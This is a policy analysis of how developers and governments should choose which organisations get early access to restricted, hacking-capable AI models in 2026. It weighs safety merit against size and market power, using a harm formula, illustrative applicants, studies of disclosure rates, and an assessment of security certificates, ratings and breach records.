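# Who should get early access to restricted AI models: safety merit, market power, and how to tell which one decides

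## What early access is and why someone has to choose

Early access is permission to use an artificial intelligence model before its developer offers that model, or one equal to it, to everyone. It became sought after in 2026, when the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI held back several of their strongest models from general release, mainly because the models were so good at breaking into computer systems, and let selected organisations use them first. A restricted model is one that its developer withholds because of a dangerous capability and offers only to selected organisations. Those organisations can repair weaknesses in their software before attackers get equally good tools, and they also have a tool that their competitors lack. Whoever selects them therefore gives them both protection and a commercial advantage, and it can be hard to tell which of the two was the reason for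 choosing a particular organisation.

### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would let a user cause serious harm. Most of the restrictions of 2026 are due to models' skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. All large programs contain flaws, and a few of these let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take control of it. A zero-day is a flaw that the program's makers do not yet know about, and an exploit is code that makes use of a flaw.

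*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model finds security vulnerabilities. The researchers placed a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment and gave the model a one-paragraph request to find one. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might lie, ran the program to check, and reported what it found, with steps to reproduce the fault. In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, it found a 27-year-old mistake in the code that tracks which parts of a network message have arrived. That code checked where an acknowledged stretch of data ended but not where it began. An attacker could send a starting point so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed and the machine crashed. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen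 other findings.

The finding is as useful for exploiting the flaw as for fixing it. The independent developer Simon Willison looked up the fix and describes it in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The maintainers had added one check, which discards any message whose stretch of data starts too early. An attacker with the information they used to place that check could have repeatedly crashed any OpenBSD machine that answers network traffic.

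Developers cannot easily keep a model's ability to patch software while removing its ability to attack it. Carlini and colleagues did not train Mythos Preview to attack software, but the general gains in coding and reasoning that made it better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was rerun with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. Engineers without security training asked it in the evening for a way into a system and had a complete exploit by morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this skill as one of Anthropic's main reasons for not releasing the model generally.

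Screening requests one by one does not solve the problem either, because defenders and attackers can make the same request. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from an owner who wants to fix them or an intruder who wants to break in. When the request does not show which, the developer has to look at who is asking, so a technical safeguard becomes a decision about people and firms.

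### Staged release and the access window

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group first, then to a larger one, and only later (if at all) to the public. This gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, and they cite the example of fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random input until it breaks. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws at first, but they are now a standard part of defence. The danger is in the meantime, because finding a flaw has become much faster than fixing one. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

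The access window is the time between the first outside access and general availability. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the window is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before similar models become generally available or reach malicious users. By that reasoning, it stops protecting anyone once another company offers an equally capable model without safeguards. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

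Early-access windows have varied considerably in length. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from a limited preview, announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), to general release in thirteen days. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this rating means that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. General customers were still to wait only days, but OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic went further and split one model into two versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different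 safeguards. Ordinary programmers can therefore use the model without waiting, but a security team that wants it without the public version's blocks still has to pass Anthropic's vetting.

OpenAI limited its June preview at the US government's request, but said in the announcement that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. Willison grants that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it. He still judged the April restriction warranted, partly because maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were by then receiving large numbers of AI-written flaw reports that turned out to be real. The evidence that the capability exists is strong, but whether early access does any good depends on who gets it and whether they use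 the time to fix flaws.

### Why places are limited

If early access protects people, the obvious policy would be to admit every honest defender. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but it was admitting about 200 at the time.

Early access is scarce partly because each organisation that can query the model directly adds to the risk of misuse. In April unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos through an outside vendor's systems. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from Cal-CSIC, California's state cybersecurity centre, Anthropic has since cut off that access and reports no other such problem. The risk is smaller when a customer receives only a result, such as a suggested patch, and cannot steer the model. Since August Anthropic has used this approach to extend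 the benefit beyond the organisations with direct access, building Mythos 5 into its own code-scanning product and starting to build it into its partners' security products.

Vetting also takes effort. Each of the roughly 150 organisations Anthropic added in June had to meet the company's security requirements before getting the model, and someone has to check that each one does.

A shortage of computing capacity can also restrict access, regardless of danger, because a large model occupies scarce chips every time someone uses it. In late April the White House opposed a plan to admit about 70 more organisations. A Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore reported a worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them without impairing the government's own use. The story relied on unnamed officials cited by the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute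 limits as it blocks wider access* adds that officials thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. If they were right, a safe and deserving applicant could be turned away because another user needs the chips.

### Who decides and who receives

Every access decision involves a developer, which builds the model; a gatekeeper, which decides who may use it; and a recipient, the organisation that gets access. One company can be both developer and gatekeeper, as Anthropic was when it set up Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software, and as OpenAI was with Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for vetted security researchers. It still helps to distinguish the two roles, because a developer that picks recipients is often choosing among its own customers, suppliers and rivals.

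A government can decide who gets early access instead, or share the decision. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers and the government would jointly select "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access. The order applies to covered frontier models, whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set with a classified benchmark. Accounts differ on how much say the government has in practice. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that company programmes would need government approval for each partner, while a White House official said that the companies alone decide timing and scope.

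Recipients are a mixed group. The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) included software makers such as Apple and Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the non-profit Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The June expansion added operators and suppliers in power, water, healthcare and communications. Google was also a launch partner. It and Microsoft compete directly with Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts both among the five major American developers of frontier AI.

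Security firms can use early access to improve the products they sell as well as to protect themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. By September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* was describing trusted-partner status as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

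### The events of 2026

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot on 5 February, and on 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview for its launch partners and over 40 other organisations. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic switched both off for all users. The department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 rule on 26 June and, as DW reported, lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June and to the public on 9 July, after the administration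 had approved a broad release, Quartz (2026) reported. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models by the start of August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, had still not published it in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On 6 October Anthropic launched a verification programme with three levels of access, open to applications from security teams, and moved Project Glasswing's members into it.

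### Safety merit, size and market power

Safety merit is the case for admitting a firm based on the harm its admission would prevent and on its custody, not on its commercial position. Custody is the firm's ability to guard the model, and anything the model finds, against leaks and misuse. The harm prevented depends largely on criticality, which is how much damage a successful attack on the firm's systems or software would do to others. Anthropic used a similar measure in June, when it estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

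Size is a firm's staff, revenue and customers. Market power is its ability to set terms or keep rivals out. Size, market power and criticality often occur together. If a billion machines run one company's operating system, that company is large and hard to avoid, and an attack on it would be disastrous.

Criticality, size and market power don't always go together, though. FFmpeg, a free library for processing video, is critical but very small. Carlini and colleagues note that nearly every major service that handles video relies on it, and projects of this type often depend on volunteers or small foundations. FFmpeg also has almost no market power, since anyone may copy the code. A national chain of clothes shops is large but not critical. It may employ fifty thousand people, yet an attack on it would mostly hurt the chain itself, and it cannot dictate prices because it has many competitors.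 Market power without size is less visible but not rare. A company of forty people that sells the only software able to run a particular laboratory instrument can charge its customers more or less what it likes.

An operator can also be critical but unable to keep a restricted model secure. Executive Order 14409 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help with cyber defence. People depend on a rural hospital, but it may have nobody on staff who could protect the model. Criticality alone does not establish safety merit either, because someone has to act on what the model finds. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, was already spending hours a day on incoming flaw reports in the spring. For a critical project in that position, more help with handling reports might prevent more harm than another source of them.

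An incumbent is a firm that is already established in its market and known to the people who decide. The word has entered the public argument through complaints about the government's unpublished framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that the big companies had read the framework while others had not. Capture is a more serious charge, meaning that a gatekeeper's decisions serve the firms it judges instead of the public purpose.

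Market position influences an access programme if it raises a firm's chance of admission beyond what its safety merit explains. Suppose two companies make hospital software, serve equally many hospitals, guard their systems equally well and would patch equally fast, but one belongs to a conglomerate that buys a great deal from the developer. If, over many such pairs, the conglomerate's firm gets in more often, market position is affecting admission. Counting famous names on a partner list can't show this. Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so a gatekeeper who cared only about safety would also have admitted Apple, Google and Microsoft early. Even a consistent advantage for the conglomerate's firms would not prove capture, since a gatekeeper in a hurry might simply choose firms where it already has contacts. Telling these explanations apart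 requires information about the firms that applied and were refused, which a list of partners leaves out.

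## What an access decision should weigh

Two applicants can both have safety merit, and a gatekeeper with one place left has to decide how much extra risk of a leak is acceptable for how much prevented harm. A simple way to compare them is to put both sides in money. The value of admitting firm i is

V = H × r − l × D

The expected net reduction in harm from admitting a firm is V = rH − lD. H is the expected harm from attacks on the firm's systems or software during the access window, including harm to its customers and the public, and r is the share of that harm that the firm can remove only because it has the model. l is the chance that admitting the firm causes a leak or misuse, and D is the harm that would follow. H, r and l differ from firm to firm, while D depends mostly on the model. Admitting a firm lowers total expected harm if V is above zero, and if places run short, the firms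 with the highest V should go first.

Revenue, staff and market share are not terms in the formula and matter only where they change H, r or l. Criticality raises H, and good custody lowers l.

### Three applicants

The figures in this example are invented, and D is $5 billion. A cloud giant that thousands of other companies depend on already has a large security team and good tools, so the restricted model removes only 5% of the harm. A 200-person company makes hospital software and has never had the staff to search its own code properly. A rural hospital group runs other companies' software and cannot patch it.

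| Applicant | H | r | H × r | l | l × D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud giant | $800m | 5% | $40m | 0.2% | $10m | $30m |
| Hospital-software maker | $300m | 30% | $90m | 0.5% | $25m | $65m |
| Rural hospital group | $20m | 5% | $1m | 1% | $50m | −$49m |
| Cloud giant with a higher r | $800m | 15% | $120m | 0.2% | $10m | $110m |

If r is 5%, giving the giant access is worth less than half as much as giving it to the software maker, although the giant faces more harm and is less likely to leak the model. If r is 15%, the giant's access is worth $110 million and the giant ranks first. The order switches at an r of about 9.4%, though the giant's size, market share and customers stay the same. A gatekeeper can infer from the giant's size that H is large and perhaps that l is small, but the order depends on what the giant could do with the model that it couldn't do without it.

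The ranking also depends on how bad a leak would be. If D were above roughly $16.7 billion, the giant would rank ahead of the software maker even with an r of 5%, because the smaller firm's higher chance of a leak would outweigh its extra benefit. A more dangerous model strengthens the case for giving access to firms with strong security, many of which are large.

The value of giving the hospital group direct access is negative, which is a reason not to do it. The value would be positive only if the group's chance of a leak were below 0.02%. The group still benefits when the software maker patches the programs the hospitals use. The gatekeeper could also send the group results, such as a list of urgent updates, without letting it query the model.

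Scoring each firm separately is a simplification. If two firms maintain the same library, the second can fix only what the first has missed, so its r falls once the first has access. Leak risk also accumulates across firms. If 200 firms each have an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. A second leak does less damage than the first, so l × D overstates the expected harm from admitting later firms. But a gatekeeper who especially fears one very large loss would still stop admitting firms sooner than the formula suggests.

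Only the risk that an admission adds belongs in l. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the unauthorised group that reached Claude Mythos Preview in April included a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where the model was, partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Turning away one more hospital or bank would not have prevented this. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, so the leak seems to have cost far less than the billions assumed here. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the security of an access programme depends on the developer's own systems, its contractors and every partner. The choice of partners affects only the last of these.

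H involves a political choice, because someone has to decide whose harm counts and how much weight to give an injured patient. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms, although many systems that the world's networks depend on are elsewhere. If H counted only American losses, a European maker of hospital software would score badly through no fault of its own. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an April post on security specialist Bruce Schneier's site, makes the related complaint that when a private company misses a flaw in the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, the harm falls on people who never had a say in the company's choices.

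### How much difference the model makes

A gatekeeper will probably find r the hardest of the four quantities to estimate, because doing so requires comparing what a firm does with the model to what it would have done without it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measures something close to r for the largest firms. It compares the flaws disclosed between October 2025 and September 2026 by 13 Project Glasswing members (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with those disclosed by 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude from its models.

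Relative to the Chinese firms, the members' disclosures rose by about 120%, or about 36 extra flaws per member each month. High-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier number. The members' own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws per firm each month to 32. The share of members' flaws that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure fell by about 70%. Vendors took no longer to fix the flaws that outsiders reported.

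Another of Mosk's comparisons is a better guide to r for a cloud giant. The members' disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to those of 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not members at launch, and this estimate is less certain. Those 26 firms could use the best public American models, as a giant without early access would. But the comparison covers only April and May, before Anthropic expanded the programme. Some of the 26 may also have been among the 40 or so unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted in April, which would make the members' advantage look smaller than it was.

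Mosk also tracked independent researchers who earn a bounty for each valid flaw they report in other companies' code. After the programme began, those who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about 2.5 times as many as before in other companies' software. The shift suggests that outsiders would have found some of the members' newly found flaws anyway, which lowers the members' r. But it also means that admitting a very large company can help firms that never get the model, because researchers turn to their code instead.

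These figures do not measure r directly, because they count disclosed flaws and Mosk cannot see whether users installed the fixes. None of the 13 members is a firm like the 200-person software maker. The study supports the claim that large firms gain from early access, but it cannot show that they gain more than small ones.

A firm also has to act in time. In the economic model of Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, early access gives a defender an exclusive head start only if it deploys its protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the model becomes public. Suppose the firm completes its work at a constant average rate μ per year, attackers get a substitute at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years. The probability that the firm makes it is

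μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, so capable attackers need about 1.05 years on average. In a six-month window, a firm that takes three months on average to deploy has a 74% chance of finishing in time, while one that takes a year has a 32% chance. In a thirteen-day window, the length of GPT-5.6 Sol's, the faster firm's chance falls to about 13%. Short windows therefore favour applicants that can act almost at once, whatever their size.

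Attackers' progress matters as much as the model's power. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, finds that the benefit of early release depends on the gap between the defender's model and the attacker's. Defenders can ship fixes while attackers are still using the previous generation of models. If attackers already have an equally good model, early access has little benefit for anyone, however impressive the model is.

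### A framework for choosing defenders

Ee and Kraprayoon, who have both worked at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, use the term "differential access" for giving defenders better AI tools than attackers. They introduced it in May 2025, almost a year before Project Glasswing, in a report that offered developers a method for choosing recipients. In this method, developers first judge how dangerous the model is, then use that to decide which of three approaches to take.

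Promote Access is for lower-risk models, which the developer makes widely available. The developer may encourage defenders to use them by offering discounts or technical help. Manage Access is for medium-risk models and some higher-risk ones. The developer checks who is asking and gives more capable versions to more trusted users. Deny by Default is for models that could, for example, give a small criminal group the skills of a state. Only a few defenders get such a model, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do. Under the framework, the developer should still help others indirectly. For instance, it could run simulated attacks on a power company's systems and report the weaknesses without giving the company the model.

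The framework suggests rating a model's danger on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A developer tests several kinds of skill and uses the highest score, so a model that scores 2 on one and 5 on another is rated 5.

The framework then assesses applicants on criticality and maturity. Criticality is an organisation's importance to the digital ecosystem or to essential services. Maturity combines its security practice with its ability to use new AI tools. Applicants should first meet a baseline that includes moderate security, no history of malicious behaviour and a record of resolving incidents. Three groups then get priority.

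| Group | Criticality | Maturity | Examples | Suggested help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | High | High | Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike | Direct access in small, trusted coalitions |
| Low-maturity critical actors | High | Low | Many energy and water operators | Tools that their suppliers and security contractors build |
| Force multipliers | Lower | High | Independent security researchers, universities | Access in controlled environments |

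The framework gives keystone defenders and low-maturity critical actors priority over force multipliers such as security researchers. Security researchers are numerous and hard to supervise, so under the framework they would probably be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities jumped.

The framework's qualities correspond roughly to the terms of the formula. Criticality is close to H, good security lowers l, and the ability to use new tools raises r. The framework has no term for what an applicant could do without the model. One of its diagrams rates defenders by multiplying maturity by criticality. The cloud giant in the example is both more critical and more mature than the software maker, so it would probably rank higher whether its r were 5% or 15%. If its r were 5% and only one of them could get access, the giant would get it even though giving it to the software maker would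 prevent more harm.

The framework also takes size into account by listing market share and revenue among the signs of criticality. Market share is a sensible indicator for an operating system, because it is close to the number of machines an attack could reach. But revenue is almost no guide to the harm from an attack on a free video library or a specialised program used in a few hundred hospitals. The framework also considers how many other organisations depend on the applicant, which would identify such cases, but a gatekeeper short of time might well rely on market share because it is easier to look up.

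### Whether large firms should go first

The best argument for starting with large firms is reach, since a fix from the maker of a widely used operating system protects every machine that installs it. Schneier on Security calls it sensible to concentrate early access among the largest vendors of such software, because they can patch before attackers catch up. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt likewise say the developers' early-access programmes have broad benefits because many organisations run the partners' products.

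Reach is already part of H, though, so it gives a large firm no further claim. Small projects can also have enormous reach. Many AI agent systems rely on LiteLLM, for instance, a Python package into which attackers slipped malicious code to steal the credentials of anyone who installed it. Ee and Kraprayoon, who describe the attack, suggest choosing defenders either by reach or by the consequences of a failure. Choosing by consequences would favour energy, water, transport and communications, where some organisations are small.

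Large firms also have people to fix what the model finds. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month from the 13 members in his estimate. He thinks a shortage of fixing capacity may be holding back the remaining disclosures, even at some of the world's richest companies. Fixing flaws is often harder for smaller organisations. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write that patching every flaw is disruptive for hospitals and utilities because they have to keep their systems running all day. A long list of unfixed flaws also helps attackers if they obtain it.

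Gatekeepers can help firms that lack capacity. Project Glasswing's members worked with outside specialists to sort through the model's findings, and many used the model to write patches. If a few months of such help would let a small firm fix its code, the help would raise the firm's r from low to high. The gatekeeper should judge the firm on the higher figure if the help costs less than the harm it prevents.

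A large firm's ability to pay damages if it lets the model escape counts in its favor because a firm with a lot to lose has a reason to be careful, which lowers l. The compensation itself only moves the loss to someone else, and V counts the total harm no matter who pays. A 200-person company could never pay $5 billion, but compulsory insurance or a limit on how many of its employees may use the model could have a similar effect on l. Size can also raise l. If a large firm lets five thousand engineers use the model, any one of them could lose a password.

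Large firms may also be cheaper to vet. Many already hold security certificates, and one review of a company with a billion users protects more people than one review of a company with a thousand. But if reviewing the software maker cost $500,000, that would be less than 1% of its $65 million value. The argument is stronger when the gatekeeper has too few reviewers, because it should then compare value per hour of review. Even if the software maker took twice as long to review as the giant, it would still provide slightly more value for the same review time, $32.5 million compared with $30 million.

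However, large firms may need the model least. The 2025 framework concedes that keystone defenders have strong reasons to adopt AI even without early access and that the market will probably solve part of the problem, but it favours early access for them because attackers could still move faster. In Commey's model, the capability that early access adds by time t is q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to the firm and here λ is the rate at which the firm would obtain a substitute on its own. Suppose a technology giant would build or buy an equivalent in three months on average. After six months, early access adds only about 14% of the model's full usefulness to that firm. For a defender at Commey's baseline, which needs about 1.43 years, it adds about 70%. The model would have to be about five times as useful to the giant for early access to add as much.

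How quickly a giant could get a substitute is uncertain. Schneier on Security points out that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. But reproducing a known example is easier than finding a new flaw, so this is weak evidence that a giant could have managed with public tools. Independent tests also put Mythos Preview well ahead. According to US government figures that Mosk cites, it scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning flaws into working attacks, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model at the time.

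Attackers can also reach large firms through weaker suppliers. In the SolarWinds attack, they put malicious code into a routine update of network-management software, and the update reached about 18,000 organisations. A large firm cannot patch a flaw in a supplier's code, which lowers the firm's r. The harm from such an attack belongs in the supplier's H, and the supplier may be a firm that nobody considered for early access. Schneier on Security lists medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software as areas that need specialists from outside the big vendors. The same post adds that language models do best on code that resembles their training data, so Mythos would probably find less in unusual software unless an expert guided it. An r of 30% for the hospital-software maker may therefore be too high if it simply points the model at its code, and more plausible if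 its engineers know where to look.

Excluding a firm once can also make its next exclusion more likely. In June, Axios suggested watching whether firms with access would build products that others could not match. Apart from its commercial value, such a head start affects safety. The 2025 framework counts experience with AI tools as a sign of maturity, so a firm that misses one restricted model looks less ready for the next. If its customers leave for a rival with access, more of them depend on the same code, and a flaw in that code does more damage. Repeated access windows of several months could start this cycle, but a thirteen-day window is unlikely to.

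These arguments support giving early access to the makers of very widely used software, most of which are large firms. They do not justify preferring the larger of two firms with similar H, r and l. As the largest firms gain access and patch the most common software, the next place is increasingly likely to do more good at a neglected supplier than at another large firm.

### Access as a reward for good security

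An access programme can also encourage firms to improve their security by rewarding good practice with admission. The security requirements that Anthropic set for new members in June could have this effect, and the company also wanted Project Glasswing to push institutions to adapt how they work to a world with cheap, powerful hacking tools. If a firm tightens its security to get in, its customers are safer even if it never uses the model to find a flaw.

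Whether a firm improves its security to get early access depends on how much doing so raises its chance of admission. Suppose early access is worth $3 million to a company and better security would cost it $1 million. If meeting a published standard raises its chance from 10% to 60%, the expected gain is $1.5 million, and the investment pays. If the gatekeeper mostly picks firms it already knows, and the same work raises the chance only from 10% to 15%, the expected gain is $150,000, which is too little to justify the work. The incentive works only if firms know the criteria and believe those criteria decide the outcome. Firms must also expect more restricted models, since few could overhaul their security within one window. Anthropic told them to expect more, writing in June that this would not be the last such challenge.

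When the incentive does work, a thousand firms might improve their security to compete for 200 places, and the 800 that miss out would still be more secure. The incentive is strongest for firms just short of the standard. A large cloud provider already meets it and has no reason to change, while a rural hospital with one IT technician is too far below it for trying to make sense.

The objection is that access given as a reward for good security may not go where it prevents the most harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chain of clothes shops with excellent security has an H of $50 million, an r of 5% and a 0.1% chance of a leak. The model would remove $2.5 million of harm, but the expected cost of a leak would be $5 million, so the value of giving the chain access is minus $2.5 million. A gatekeeper that ranked applicants by security practice would admit the chain before the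 hospital-software maker, whose value is $65 million. Good security can also reduce the model's benefit, because a careful firm has already found many of its own flaws.

A gatekeeper can keep most of the incentive for good security by requiring it for entry, then choosing among the firms that qualify by how much harm they would prevent. The 2025 framework similarly applies a baseline before its ranking. The shops would pass the security check but lose out to the software maker. The gatekeeper could still reward them without using a scarce place, for example with cheaper use of public models or a faster review next time.

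A security condition that is too low does little to protect the model, and one that is too high shuts out organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. Applying it also requires someone who can tell whether an organisation would keep the model secure or just has good paperwork. If a water company cannot meet a sensible standard, the gatekeeper or a government could pay for the security work before considering access, or give the model to the firm that maintains the company's control software.

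## Whether a firm's safety practice can be measured

A gatekeeper cannot observe how likely an applicant is to leak a restricted model. Outside firms have held such models for less than a year, and too few leaks have come to light to estimate how often firms with good or bad security lose one. Gatekeepers therefore have to use substitutes such as certificates, outside ratings, breach records, patching times and test attacks. Researchers have compared some of these with data breaches, the nearest test available, but a thief who wants a restricted model may be more skilled than one who wants credit card numbers.

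### Certificates

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, the rules and mechanisms that protect its customers' data. Schoenfeld, in *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, collected reports by hand from the wider family of SOC audits, which typically cover data security, privacy and the accuracy of data processing. At Amazon Web Services, for example, Ernst & Young evaluated 92 controls. About 29% of S&P 500 companies had SOC audits, and firms that had them paid about $900,000 a year more in audit-related fees.

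A company undergoing a SOC 2 audit chooses its auditor and the systems the report covers, so it can look for a lenient auditor and leave out its messiest systems. Schoenfeld points out that SOC 2 auditors must meet the same independence rules as auditors of financial accounts. Those rules may limit leniency, but they don't stop a company from leaving systems out.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a firm shows an outside auditor that it identifies its risks, makes people responsible for them and reviews the results. Here too, the firm chooses what the certificate covers, and it can leave out controls if it explains why it doesn't need them. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), suggests that certified organisations can still lack basic protections.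 It surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, a British certificate that covers five areas of basic technical protection. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 55%.

The US Department of Defense's certificate leaves firms less choice. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) sets 110 requirements for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. On the stricter of two routes, an outside assessor checks the contractor every three years, and the contractor confirms each year that it still complies. A contractor that scores at least 80% can pass conditionally, but then has 180 days to fix the rest before a second check. The department developed CMMC because it no longer wanted to take contractors' word for their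 security.

Contractors still hire their own assessors under CMMC. They can also keep the sensitive information in an enclave, a separate part of the network, and have only that part certified. For a restricted model, a certified enclave might be what a gatekeeper wants, if staff use the model only inside it. A certificate for some other part of the firm would be very weak evidence of how well the firm protects the model.

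### Ratings, breach records, patching times and test attacks

Rating companies score a firm's security without entering its systems. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (Hu, Levi and colleagues, 2022) describes the scores of one such company, Bitsight, which run from 250 to 900 and are based on signs visible on the internet, such as how quickly a firm updates its software and whether its computers send spam. The firm does not have to pay for an audit, and a gatekeeper could compare thousands of applicants at once. But a firm can improve its score by tidying up the machines that face the internet and neglecting the rest. The score also can't measure how many employees would share a password to the model.

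Breach records are easy to look up but also easy to misread. Hu and colleagues matched 38,345 firms in healthcare, oil and gas, and retail with public records and found that only 3.29% had a breach in three years. As an invented example, suppose half of a programme's applicants are careful firms with a 2% chance of a recorded breach over the same period, and half are careless firms with a 10% chance. A clean record lowers the probability that an applicant is careless only from 50% to 48%, while a recorded breach raises it to 83%. A breach is therefore worth asking about, but a clean record is almost no evidence that a firm is careful.

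A firm can also have a clean record because it never noticed the intruder or never told anyone. The UK government reported in 2026 that half of small businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. That figure includes failed attacks, so it isn't comparable with the 3.29%, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many incidents never reach public records.

Patching time affects both sides of the value formula. A firm that patches quickly can use the model within the access window, and it gives intruders fewer ways in. The relevant time for a software maker runs from the report of a flaw to the release of a fix, and for a hospital from that release to installation. Rating companies can see some of this from outside, but the rest is in the firm's own records, and a gatekeeper would have to check a sample of them. A firm can make its figures look better by starting the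 clock late or by classing serious flaws as minor. Averages can also mislead. A firm that fixes 95 trivial flaws in a day each and takes a year over each of five dangerous ones has a median patching time of one day and a mean of about 19 days.

In a penetration test, specialists attack a firm's systems with its permission and report how far they got. This tests the defences themselves, while a certificate may mostly test procedures. *No Silver Bullet* (2025) reports interviews with small Danish software companies about how they prove their security to business customers. One company had outsiders test its software every year. Participants doubted that certificates guarantee security, and some customers would accept other proof instead. That flexibility helps small firms, but the firm usually chooses the tester, the systems and the dates, and it can show customers only the reports it likes.

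A gatekeeper could avoid this by commissioning the test itself. It might use the restricted model, since Anthropic's search of OpenBSD suggests that this would be cheap. An applicant that agreed to the test would get a list of flaws to fix even if it was not admitted. But the test would reveal little about dishonest employees or whether the firm gives too many people access.

### Whether these measures predict breaches

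Ratings predict breaches, but they add little for someone who already knows a firm's size and sector. Hu and colleagues trained a statistical model on 70% of their firms and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this with 20 random splits. They measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a firm that had a breach than to one that did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model that used only the number of employees and the sector was right 76.5% of the time, and adding Bitsight's scores raised this to 77.8%.

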